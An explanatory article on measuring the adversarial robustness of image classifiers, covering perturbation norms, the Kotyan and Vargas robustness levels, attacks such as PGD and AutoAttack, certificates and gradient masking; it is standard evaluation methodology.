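# Grading the adversarial robustness of image classifiers: levels, attacks and certificates under L0, L2 and L-infinity budgets

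## Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that reads the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost without error may still mislabel a photograph that somebody has altered on purpose, even when a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and a classifier's resistance to such alterations its adversarial robustness. Grading this robustness requires deciding how to measure an alteration, how large an alteration to allow, and whether to attack the classifier or prove that no attack can succeed.

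Most published grades are based on two public collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, which classifiers usually have to sort into 1,000 classes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs imperceptibly until a leading ImageNet network misclassified a dog or a bus as an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast one-step attack and an early form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, initially cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%,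 but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, broke it on every image they tried. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a stronger, multi-step attack and kept 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Among the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for small changes to every pixel, the most robust scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under a tougher set of attacks.

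### The problem stated formally

Write an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one number for each colour channel of each pixel, and write y for its correct label. The network computes a score f_c(x) for every class c, and its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. An attacker adds a list of changes δ. Given a way of measuring size, written ‖δ‖, and a budget ε, the attacker looks for a δ that satisfies

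F(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues included it in their first formulation, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) keep it in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. The changes available to the attacker differ from image to image under this condition, because a white pixel cannot get any brighter.

The formula treats y as the correct label for the altered image too. This assumes that small changes do not alter the true class, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The assumption fails when the budget is large enough. If the attacker may change every value by 0.5, any picture can become a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Whoever sets the budget has to judge how small it must be for people to still give the altered image the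 same label.

Papers define a successful attack differently. The condition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Some papers also compare the new prediction with the original prediction rather than with the correct label. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within ε of x. A classifier that gives every image the same label meets this definition everywhere, so a useful grade counts an image only if the prediction is both correct and stable.

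A fixed-budget attack searches for a change of size at most ε that causes an error, whereas a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes one. If r(x) is the size of that smallest change, the classifier is breakable at budget ε exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. One ideal minimum-norm search would thus determine whether the classifier is breakable at any given budget. Actual searches are approximate, and the change they return may be larger than r(x).

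### Three measures of size

The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any single channel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image by a small amount. Image files usually store each channel value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write these budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight steps.

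The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

It limits a total, which the attacker can spread thinly or spend in one place.

The L0 size of a change is the number of pixels it alters, regardless of how much. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but the literature calls it one. A colour pixel has three channel values, and Carlini and Wagner count it as changed if any of them differs. Other authors count channel values. If a change touches k pixels and m channel values, then k ≤ m ≤ 3k, and the two counts give different guarantees. A classifier that withstands every change to three channel values also withstands every change to one pixel. The reverse does not hold, because the three values may lie in different pixels.

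For images scaled to [0, 1], no value can move by more than 1, and the sizes obey a chain of inequalities:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √m · ‖δ‖∞ ≤ √(3k) · ‖δ‖∞ ≤ √(3k).

The first step holds because the sum of squares includes the largest square. The second holds because the sum has m non-zero terms, none larger than the largest square. So a limit on the number of changed pixels implies a limit on L2 size. A limit on L2 size implies almost nothing about the number of changed pixels. In an 8-bit image every changed value moves by at least 1/255, which gives m ≤ (255 · ‖δ‖₂)², but at an L2 size of 0.5 this allows 16,256 changed values, more than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The same inequalities convert a certificate under one norm into a usually much weaker one under another. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) treats this conversion as the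 trivial baseline.

### One L2 size, two very different changes

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and 3,072 channel values. One attacker might shift every value by 8/255, while another might change only one pixel, from black to white.

| Change | L-infinity size | L2 size | L0 in pixels | L0 in channel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
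| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 3 |

The shift has an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.739, and the white pixel has an L2 size of √3 ≈ 1.732, so an L2 budget of 1.74 allows both changes. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows only the shift, and an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the white pixel.

Equal L2 size does not mean equal effect either. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Moving every value by ε in the direction that increases the score raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the 3,072 weights have average magnitude a, a shift of 8/255 raises the score by about 96a. The white pixel changes only three values, so it moves the score by at most 3a if their weights are of typical size. Thousands of invisible changes can therefore add up to a large effect, though the factor of 32 is only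 an illustration, because real networks are not linear and some pixels matter far more than others.

The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both for its public leaderboard of robust models. Bunzel calls the L2 budget the weaker threat, and the leaderboard averages are consistent with this. Models still classify 76.36% of images correctly under L2 attack and 53.44% under L-infinity attack, although the two averages cover different models. Neither budget contains the other. The L2 budget lets an attacker change a single channel value by about 127 steps, while the L-infinity budget allows only 8. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the whole image, the L2 budget allows only 2.3 steps per value, while the L-infinity budget still allows 8.

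The L2 size of a change also grows with the number of pixels in the image. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, shifting every value by 4/255 has an L2 size of 6.09. This is three and a half times the L2 size of the CIFAR-10 example, although each value shifts by only half as much. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, give this as one reason to grade with L0 and L-infinity alone, at fixed budgets that they call robustness levels. Their other reason is a constructed image that a person can no longer recognise, although its change has an L2 size of only 356 on the 0-to-255 scale. They compare this with a maximum of 765 for a one-pixel change, but 765 is the plain sum of three changes of 255, and the L2 size of a one-pixel change is at most 442. Their argument still holds after this correction. On the unit scale their change has an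 L2 size of 1.40, which is smaller than both changes in the table, but only theirs makes the image unrecognisable, so L2 size is a poor guide to what a person notices. Carlini and Wagner are more cautious and don't choose a best distance, on the ground that none matches human perception perfectly.

Comparing figures across papers requires checking their scales first. Szegedy and colleagues, for instance, report "distortion" as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel. Their value of 0.058 for a small network on handwritten digits (784 pixels) corresponds to an L2 size of 1.62.

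### Robust accuracy as a function of the budget

For a given norm and set of test images, the true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change of size at most ε. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. As ε grows it can only fall or stay level, because every change allowed at 4/255 is still allowed at 8/255. Robust accuracy at ε is also the share of images whose smallest successful change has size r(x) > ε.

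The robust accuracy that evaluators report is the share of images that the classifier gets right and their attacks fail to break. This measured accuracy can rise as the budget grows, because an attack may search badly at a large budget. Any such rise is due to a flaw in the attack, and Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget partly to catch these flaws.

The curve also matters because the ranking of two classifiers can change with the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks at three L-infinity budgets. At 1/255, a network with adversarial training still classified 62% of the images correctly, compared with 57% for a network with certified training, which minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. At 4/255 the certified network was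 ahead, with 43% to 32%, and at 8/255 it was ahead with 27% to 8%. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second.

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, but the denominator varies between papers. Cinà and colleagues divide by all test images. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by only the images that the classifier got right before the attack. For the model with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, the success rate is 24.7% under the first convention and 19.6% under the second.

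### The bracket between attack and certificate

For one image, define the margin under a change δ as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(δ) = f_y(x + δ) − max f_c(x + δ), over all c ≠ y.

The prediction is correct as long as the margin is positive, so the classifier is robust at a given input if the smallest margin over all allowed δ is positive. Computing that minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Evaluators instead use attacks to bound the minimum from above and certificates to bound it from below. An attack tries particular changes, and every margin it finds is at least as large as the minimum. If one of these margins is negative, the attack has found an adversarial example and the classifier is not robust at that input. If all of them are positive,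 a better attack might still succeed. A certificate computes a number that provably cannot exceed the minimum. If that number is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. If it is negative, the classifier may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose.

Over a whole test set this gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack.

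Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 images wrong before any attack, attacks at the chosen budget break another 290, and certificates cover 480. Robust accuracy as measured by the attacks is then 65%, and certified accuracy is 48%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, and the uncertainty comes entirely from the 170 images that were classified correctly but neither broken nor certified. If an image is both broken and certified, either the attack program or the certification program has an error, unless the certificate holds only at a stated confidence, in which case the image may be one of the rare failures which that confidence level allows.

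Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy only if both refer to the same classifier, images, norm and budget. Some papers report error instead of accuracy, in which case the certificate gives the upper bound and the attack gives the lower.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, that attacks and certificates would agree if either were perfect, because an attack that never missed an existing adversarial example would itself be a complete verifier. In practice, the gap between them depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares certificates with attacks on five networks over 10,000 test images. An adversarially trained network held up well under attack, but its certificate guaranteed far less robustness than the attack results suggested.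 Only the network trained with certification in mind combined robustness with a fairly small gap.

Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard for this reason, judging that the upper bounds from attacks are usually much closer to the true robust accuracy. But their numbers can go out of date. Mangal and colleagues note that measured robust accuracy depends on which attacks existed at the time, and that a new attack can lower the figure for an unchanged network.

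## Defining the levels: norm, budgets and pass mark

A full curve of robust accuracy against budget takes a lot of computing to draw and is awkward to quote. A robustness level replaces the curve with a single test that has one norm, one budget and a pass mark. Kotyan and Vargas proposed the scheme that gave these levels their name, first in 2019 and then, with the same main results, in PLOS ONE in April 2022. Nearly every choice in the scheme is open to dispute, so it is a useful example for anyone setting their own levels.

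### The Kotyan and Vargas levels

The scheme responds to four complaints about earlier evaluations. Many attacks need gradients, so they cannot test a classifier that has none. Most papers test under only one or two norms. Some attacks produce images that no person could recognise. Testing at one budget can miss very different behaviour at another. Kotyan and Vargas therefore use only black-box attacks, under two norms, with four fixed budgets for each norm.

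The budgets are 1, 3, 5 and 10 under both norms, measured in pixels for L0 and in steps on the 0-to-255 scale for L-infinity, so L-infinity level 10 is a budget of 10/255. A classifier that passes the first L0 level is "1-pixel-safe", one that passes the first L-infinity level is "1-threshold-safe", and so on up to 10. A classifier passes a level only if the attack success rate, which the paper calls "adversarial accuracy", is 0%.

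One pixel is the smallest L0 budget that an 8-bit image permits and one step is the smallest L-infinity budget, but the two have little else in common. A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours), few enough to try them all in principle. If every channel value may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 3^3,072 possible changes, a number with 1,466 digits.

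### The threshold attack

For the pixel levels, Kotyan and Vargas extended an existing one-pixel attack, which searches for a position and a colour. For the L-infinity levels they built a new one, the threshold attack. It needs nothing from the classifier except its confidence in each class. At level t it looks for the change δ that solves

minimise confidence in the correct class at x + δ,  subject to |δᵢ| ≤ t for every channel value i.

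On a CIFAR-10 image this is a search over 3,072 numbers, each between −t and t.

The search method is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general-purpose optimiser that works without gradients. It draws a batch of candidate changes from a normal distribution, queries the classifier on each one and ranks them by how far they lower the confidence. Then it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, stretches the distribution along the directions that worked, and draws again. It resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The distribution starts with a spread of t/4, and the search can query the classifier up to 39,200 times per image.

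Kotyan and Vargas chose CMA-ES after comparing it with differential evolution, which creates new candidates by recombining old ones. They ran both on two networks at all four levels. CMA-ES did better in all eight L-infinity comparisons. On ResNet, a standard image network, it broke 33% of images at one step, while differential evolution broke 5% even though it was allowed nearly eight times as many queries. When the attacks could change only a single pixel, differential evolution broke 24% and CMA-ES 12%. So changing the search method, with the same network and perturbation budget, can double a success rate or multiply it by six.

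The paper makes two claims for the threshold attack that its own numbers do not support. One is that the attack outperforms established ones. On the undefended DenseNet, it broke 69% of images with a budget of three steps, while PGD (projected gradient descent, the iterative gradient attack of Mądry and colleagues) broke only 52% with a budget of eight. But PGD uses the gradients and had the larger budget, so a sound run should have broken at least as many images. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that something is hiding the gradient or that the gradient attack needs fixing. The single-iteration gradient attack already reached 50%, and nineteen further iterations added almost nothing, which suggests that the gradients had vanished on images the network classified very confidently.

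The paper also claims that the threshold attack needs only about 12% of the perturbation of the one-pixel attack. But the average L2 sizes it reports, on the 0-to-255 scale, are about 39 for the threshold attack at one step and between 172 and 192 for the one-pixel attack, so the ratio is above 20% on every network. The claim also compares the attacks by L2 size, a measure that Kotyan and Vargas reject elsewhere in the paper.

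### Results on ten classifiers

Kotyan and Vargas attacked 100 random CIFAR-10 images on each of seven networks and three defences. LeNet is a small early network. CapsNet, which passes information between groups of neurons called capsules, differs most in design from the other networks. The three defences all use ResNet. They are adversarial training; total variance minimisation, which rebuilds a smoother version of the image before classification; and feature squeezing, which coarsens the image, for instance by reducing its colour depth.

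| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success (%) with 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 pixels | Attack success (%) at 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.12% | 11 / 55 / 75 / 94 | 15 / 97 / 98 / 100 |
| DenseNet | 94.54% | 9 / 43 / 66 / 78 | 23 / 68 / 72 / 74 |
| ResNet | 92.67% | 12 / 52 / 73 / 85 | 33 / 71 / 76 / 83 |
| Network in Network | 90.87% | 18 / 62 / 81 / 90 | 11 / 86 / 88 / 92 |
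| AllConv | 88.46% | 11 / 31 / 57 / 77 | 9 / 70 / 73 / 75 |
| CapsNet | 79.03% | 21 / 37 / 49 / 57 | 13 / 34 / 72 / 97 |
| LeNet | 73.57% | 58 / 86 / 94 / 99 | 44 / 96 / 100 / 100 |
| Adversarial training | 87.11% | 22 / 52 / 66 / 86 | 3 / 12 / 25 / 57 |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 16 / 12 / 20 / 24 | 4 / 4 / 6 / 14 |
| Feature squeezing | 92.37% | 17 / 49 / 69 / 78 | 26 / 63 / 66 / 74 |

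No classifier passed even level 1 under either norm. The networks are old and the attacks were weak by current standards, so the figures are now useful mainly as history and for comparing the two columns.

The adversarially trained network shows the sharpest contrast. One step broke only 3% of its images, compared with 33% for plain ResNet, but one pixel broke 22%, compared with 12% for plain ResNet. Kotyan and Vargas attribute this to the training examples, which all came from an L-infinity attack. CapsNet shows the opposite pattern at the top level, where ten pixels broke 57% of its images and ten steps broke 97%. Even where the two rates are close, the attacks break some different images. Ten pixels broke 85% of ResNet's images and ten steps broke 83%, but around 17% of the images fell to only one of the two attacks.

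The paper attributes all its pixel results for the ten classifiers to CMA-ES, but the CapsNet row matches the earlier run with differential evolution. CMA-ES reached only 41% on CapsNet at ten pixels. The higher figure is still better to use, because each broken image proves a weakness, whichever search found it. The other rows probably understate the effect of changing one pixel, since differential evolution had broken twice as many ResNet images as CMA-ES.

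The row for total variance minimisation has a plainer fault, as success falls from 16% with one pixel to 12% with three. A perfect search would have broken at least the same 16 images, so the three-pixel search missed at least four of them. It had to find fifteen numbers instead of five, with no more queries. The defence may have made the search harder still, because total variance minimisation usually rebuilds the image from randomly chosen pixels, and Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail. An evaluator can remove this fault without further queries by counting any image broken at one level as broken at every higher level of the same norm.

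### Whether L0 and L-infinity suffice

Kotyan and Vargas leave out L1 (the plain sum of all changes) and L2, arguing that both limit only the total change and so allow unrecognisable images. They say L0 and L-infinity constrain how the change spreads over the image and so guarantee its quality. Their evidence is the unrecognisable image with an L2 size of 356 on the 0-to-255 scale. The journal version still compares that figure with the L1 size of a one-pixel change, 765, instead of the L2 size, 442.

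That image is evidence only against a large L2 budget. The conventional L2 budget of 0.5 is 127.5 on the same scale, and the unrecognisable image lies at nearly three times that distance. L-infinity has the same problem at large budgets: on CIFAR-10, as Carlini and colleagues note, noise of size 0.2 (51/255) leaves most images completely unrecognisable. The formal part of the argument mostly restates the definitions of L0 and L-infinity, and neither norm controls where the changed pixels lie.

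Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the guarantee directly. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 784 grey pixels, and tried to change which digit a person sees within L0 and L-infinity limits. For each of 100 digits, their program found the most similar training image of another digit, shifted and rotated it to match, and copied over as few of the differing pixels as possible. Forty people then labelled the results. In 55 of the 100 cases, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit, and the successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels. Under L-infinity, the program changed the digit in 21% of cases at a budget of 0.3 and in 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand at 0.4, the digit changed in 88% of cases.

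A robustness test at such a budget rewards a network for ignoring changes that should alter its label. On the L0 images in which people now saw a different digit, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time. A network built to resist L0 changes gave it 38% of the time, yet would score better on the test.

These budgets are much larger than the Kotyan and Vargas levels. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is more than seven times level 10, and 25 pixels are 3% of an MNIST digit, whereas ten pixels are 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiment therefore does not show that the levels are too high, but it does refute the idea that the choice of norm can guarantee valid images. Tramèr and colleagues also give a general reason why no simple distance could guarantee them. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example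 of each class would be enough to classify any new image perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

Smaller changes can also mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The problem is most troubling at 8/255, the standard budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a very robust CIFAR-10 network, attacked it at that budget and showed people the images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked test images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, so the exact share is uncertain. The result may also be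 specific to robust networks, because attacks on them tend to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary networks do.

### Choosing norms and budgets

Kotyan and Vargas were right that one norm is not enough, and later work with much stronger attacks confirms it. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) tested four public CIFAR-10 networks, adversarially trained at 8/255, against an attacker who could change 20 pixels. The networks' accuracy was 85% to 92% on unaltered images but only 5% to 7% under attack, a weakness that a grade under L-infinity alone would not reveal. The best network that Zhong and Liu trained against few-pixel attacks kept a robust accuracy of 61.7%.

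The threat should determine which norms to include. L0 changes, which alter a few pixels, resemble broken pixels on a screen or, if the pixels are adjacent, a sticker on a road sign. L-infinity changes suit an attacker who edits the digital file and wants nobody to notice. L2 covers mixtures of the two, and leaving it out because one image at 356 looks bad would also prevent comparison with published L2 results. None of these norms covers a small rotation or shift of the whole picture, as Kotyan and Vargas acknowledge. Carlini and colleagues accept that such budgets are a poor match for real attackers but defend them as a minimum, since a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

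The usual budgets come more from convention than from measurement. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. They gave no reason for the number beyond the general aim that the permitted changes should capture what looks similar to people. For MNIST they used 0.3, nearly ten times as much. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020 with budgets of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet. They describe these as "thresholds established in the literature", chosen so that the true label should stay the same. The estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that 8/255 does not quite meet that condition. The budgets persist because results at any other budget are hard to compare with other results, and Bunzel still uses the same ones in 2026.

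Few-pixel attacks have no budget that is as widely accepted. Zhong and Liu use 20 pixels for their main CIFAR-10 results and also report 10 and 15, counting pixels rather than channel values. Twenty pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the same share of a 224 × 224 photograph would be 980 pixels, so the same budget can't be used for other image sizes.

The Kotyan and Vargas levels miss most of these conventions. Their L-infinity levels skip both 4/255 and 8/255, and their pixel levels stop at 10 rather than 20. Better levels for CIFAR-10 today would be, say, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 under L-infinity, 1, 5, 10 and 20 pixels under L0, and 0.5 under L2. These keep the smallest possible budget under each of the two original norms and include a budget with published results for comparison under all three. Carlini and colleagues also advise running attacks at budgets large enough for them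 to succeed on every image. Those runs check the attack and should not count towards the grade.

The evaluator should justify any top budget for the images being tested. The direct way is to attack a robust network at that budget, show the altered images to a few people without the original labels, and lower the budget if they often disagree with those labels. An undefended network is a poor choice for this check because attacks on it may produce harmless-looking noise, making the budget appear safer than it is.

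### Choosing the pass mark

No model meets a pass mark of zero failures at the usual budgets, although the rule is easy to state, isn't open to negotiation, and suits settings where one successful attack is a disaster. Attacks at 8/255 still make the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list misclassify about a fifth of the images it first gets right, so it would receive the same grade as a network with no defence. If people reject the original label on a tenth of the attacked images, a classifier could pass only by giving answers on those images that people consider wrong.

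A 0% attack success rate is also hard to measure reliably. A classifier that fails on 1% of images would pass a test of 100 images more than a third of the time, and a weak attack makes passing even easier. Kotyan and Vargas warn against judging classifiers by the budget at which attacks reach 100% success, because a few images that are unusually hard to attack may determine the result. A 0% threshold has a similar problem, since a few unusually easy images can determine whether a classifier passes.

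A success rate also leaves out mistakes on unaltered images, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would be 10-pixel-safe and 10-threshold-safe. The defences in the table show a milder form of this problem. At one step, attacks succeeded on 3% of images for the adversarially trained network and 4% for total variance minimisation. If these are shares of correctly classified images, as Kotyan and Vargas assume when they convert one such rate into accuracy, robust accuracy is about 84% for the first network and about 46% for the second.

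The alternative is to set the pass mark as a share of all test images. Croce and colleagues score models this way, by robust accuracy, but they only rank the models and set no threshold for passing. An evaluator who needs a verdict has to choose the share before seeing the results, based on how much harm an error would do. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a sensible ceiling is human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at roughly 90% agreement with the original labels on attacked images. At one step or one pixel, where an attack is far less likely to change the correct label, the pass mark can reasonably be much stricter.

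The word "safe" is harder to defend under either rule. A label like "1-pixel-safe" implies a guarantee, but it rests on a search that stopped after about 40,000 queries per image, and the drop from 16% to 12% shows that this search could miss adversarial examples. Unless a certificate backs the label, it is more honest to report 61.7% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set against changes to 20 pixels and name the attacks used.

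## Testing L-infinity levels by attack

Nearly every published grade under an L-infinity budget comes from projected gradient descent (PGD) or a set of attacks built around it. PGD is a white-box attack, so the evaluator needs the network's weights. Because PGD only searches for adversarial examples, running it badly can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Projected gradient descent step by step

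PGD tries to raise a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it. In the version that Bartoldson and colleagues use, each step replaces the current change δ with a new one:

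δ_new = proj( δ + s · sign(∇L) ).

The attack begins by changing every channel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. It then computes the gradient ∇L, whose entry for each channel value shows how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the value by the step size s in that direction. Ignoring the magnitudes makes sense under L-infinity because each channel value can change by up to ε, however much the others change. Finally, the projection (proj) cuts any change beyond ±ε back to that limit and keeps the image valid.

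For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the random start might raise a channel value from 100 to 105 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the gradient is positive for the next two steps, the value rises to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The other 3,071 values have also moved by then, so the gradient may change sign and lower this value to 106.

The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 to generate training examples. Ten such steps can move a value by 20/255, enough to cross the full permitted range of 16/255. Ten steps of 0.5/255 could move it by only 5/255, and the attack would end close to its random start. Croce and colleagues list unsuitable step sizes and step counts among the reasons published robustness figures are too high.

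The loss may have several peaks within the budget, and a single run climbs only one of them. Evaluators therefore restart the attack from new random points and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. Averaging over runs, or over different attacks, would overstate robustness because failed attempts would raise the score even for images that another attempt broke. Croce and colleagues mention an older benchmark, DEEPSEC, that averaged in this way.

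Even a well-tuned PGD run can fail on a very confident network. As p approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and floating-point rounding can erase it, leaving PGD without a gradient sign to set the direction of its step. Multiplying a network's final scores by 1,000 can produce this effect. The network's predictions don't change and the same adversarial examples still work, but PGD may no longer find any of them.

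### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, and none of them needs tuning by hand.

The first attack is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls. It covers the ordinary case, where the network's gradients are usable but an evaluator might have picked a poor step size.

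The second uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(f_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The numerator is the margin of the correct class, so raising this loss pushes the correct class below its nearest rival. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss does not change. This part therefore catches networks that withstand the first attack only because they are confident.

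The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack: it targets one wrong class at a time and looks for the nearest point to the original image where the network switches to that class. FAB can succeed where attacks that maximize a loss within a fixed budget get stuck.

The last is the Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified. It uses only the network's output scores, so it can work against networks whose gradients are missing or misleading.

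On ordinary adversarially trained networks, other attacks rarely lower robust accuracy much further than AutoAttack does. RobustBench lists eleven CIFAR-10 networks whose developers also ran another attack, MultiTargeted, and it never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.13 points. Plain PGD also does fairly well on such networks. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of it for their large experiments because it takes much less compute, and they put the resulting accuracies about 1% above AutoAttack's. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 46% accuracy in their own 2017 tests, still has 44.04% on the leaderboard.

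### Signs of gradient masking

Larger errors come from gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) call masking and similar obfuscation the most common causes of incorrect robustness claims.

RobustBench excludes three designs that tend to hinder gradient attacks. Some networks have zero gradients almost everywhere, for instance because they first round the pixel values to a few levels. Others make random choices during classification, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. A third group solves an optimisation problem for every image, which makes the gradient very slow or impossible to compute. Croce and colleagues found that these defences often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust, unless they come with a certificate.

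Masking usually leaves traces in the results, and most of them are cheap to look for.

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack breaks images that white-box attacks could not | Run the Square Attack last and count how many more images it breaks |
| Many PGD steps do hardly better than one | Look for zero gradients, and switch from cross-entropy to a margin loss |
| Accuracy keeps falling with each restart | Add restarts until the figure settles |
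| Adversarial examples made on another network work better than a direct attack | Attack a similar undefended network and try the results on the defended one |
| Accuracy rises with the budget, or stays high at an enormous one | Plot accuracy against budget up to 128/255, where any image can become plain grey |

AutoAttack automates the first check by printing a warning if the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and the Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running the Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.40%.

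### When a defence needs its own attack

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, so it cannot be standardised. Designing one also takes time and skill. RobustBench therefore treats adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack and publishes the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

Any defence that uses one of the three excluded designs or triggers the warning needs an adaptive attack. If a component has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real component forwards but use a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, although Croce and colleagues warn that this is sometimes not enough.

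Another case, based on the leaderboard, is adding a new component to a network that is already robust. MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small deviations of a trained network's internal signals from their average. The neural ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. Both appeared to improve on the underlying networks. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255. One result, from RobustBench, is on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

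| Defence | Images | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | (none) |

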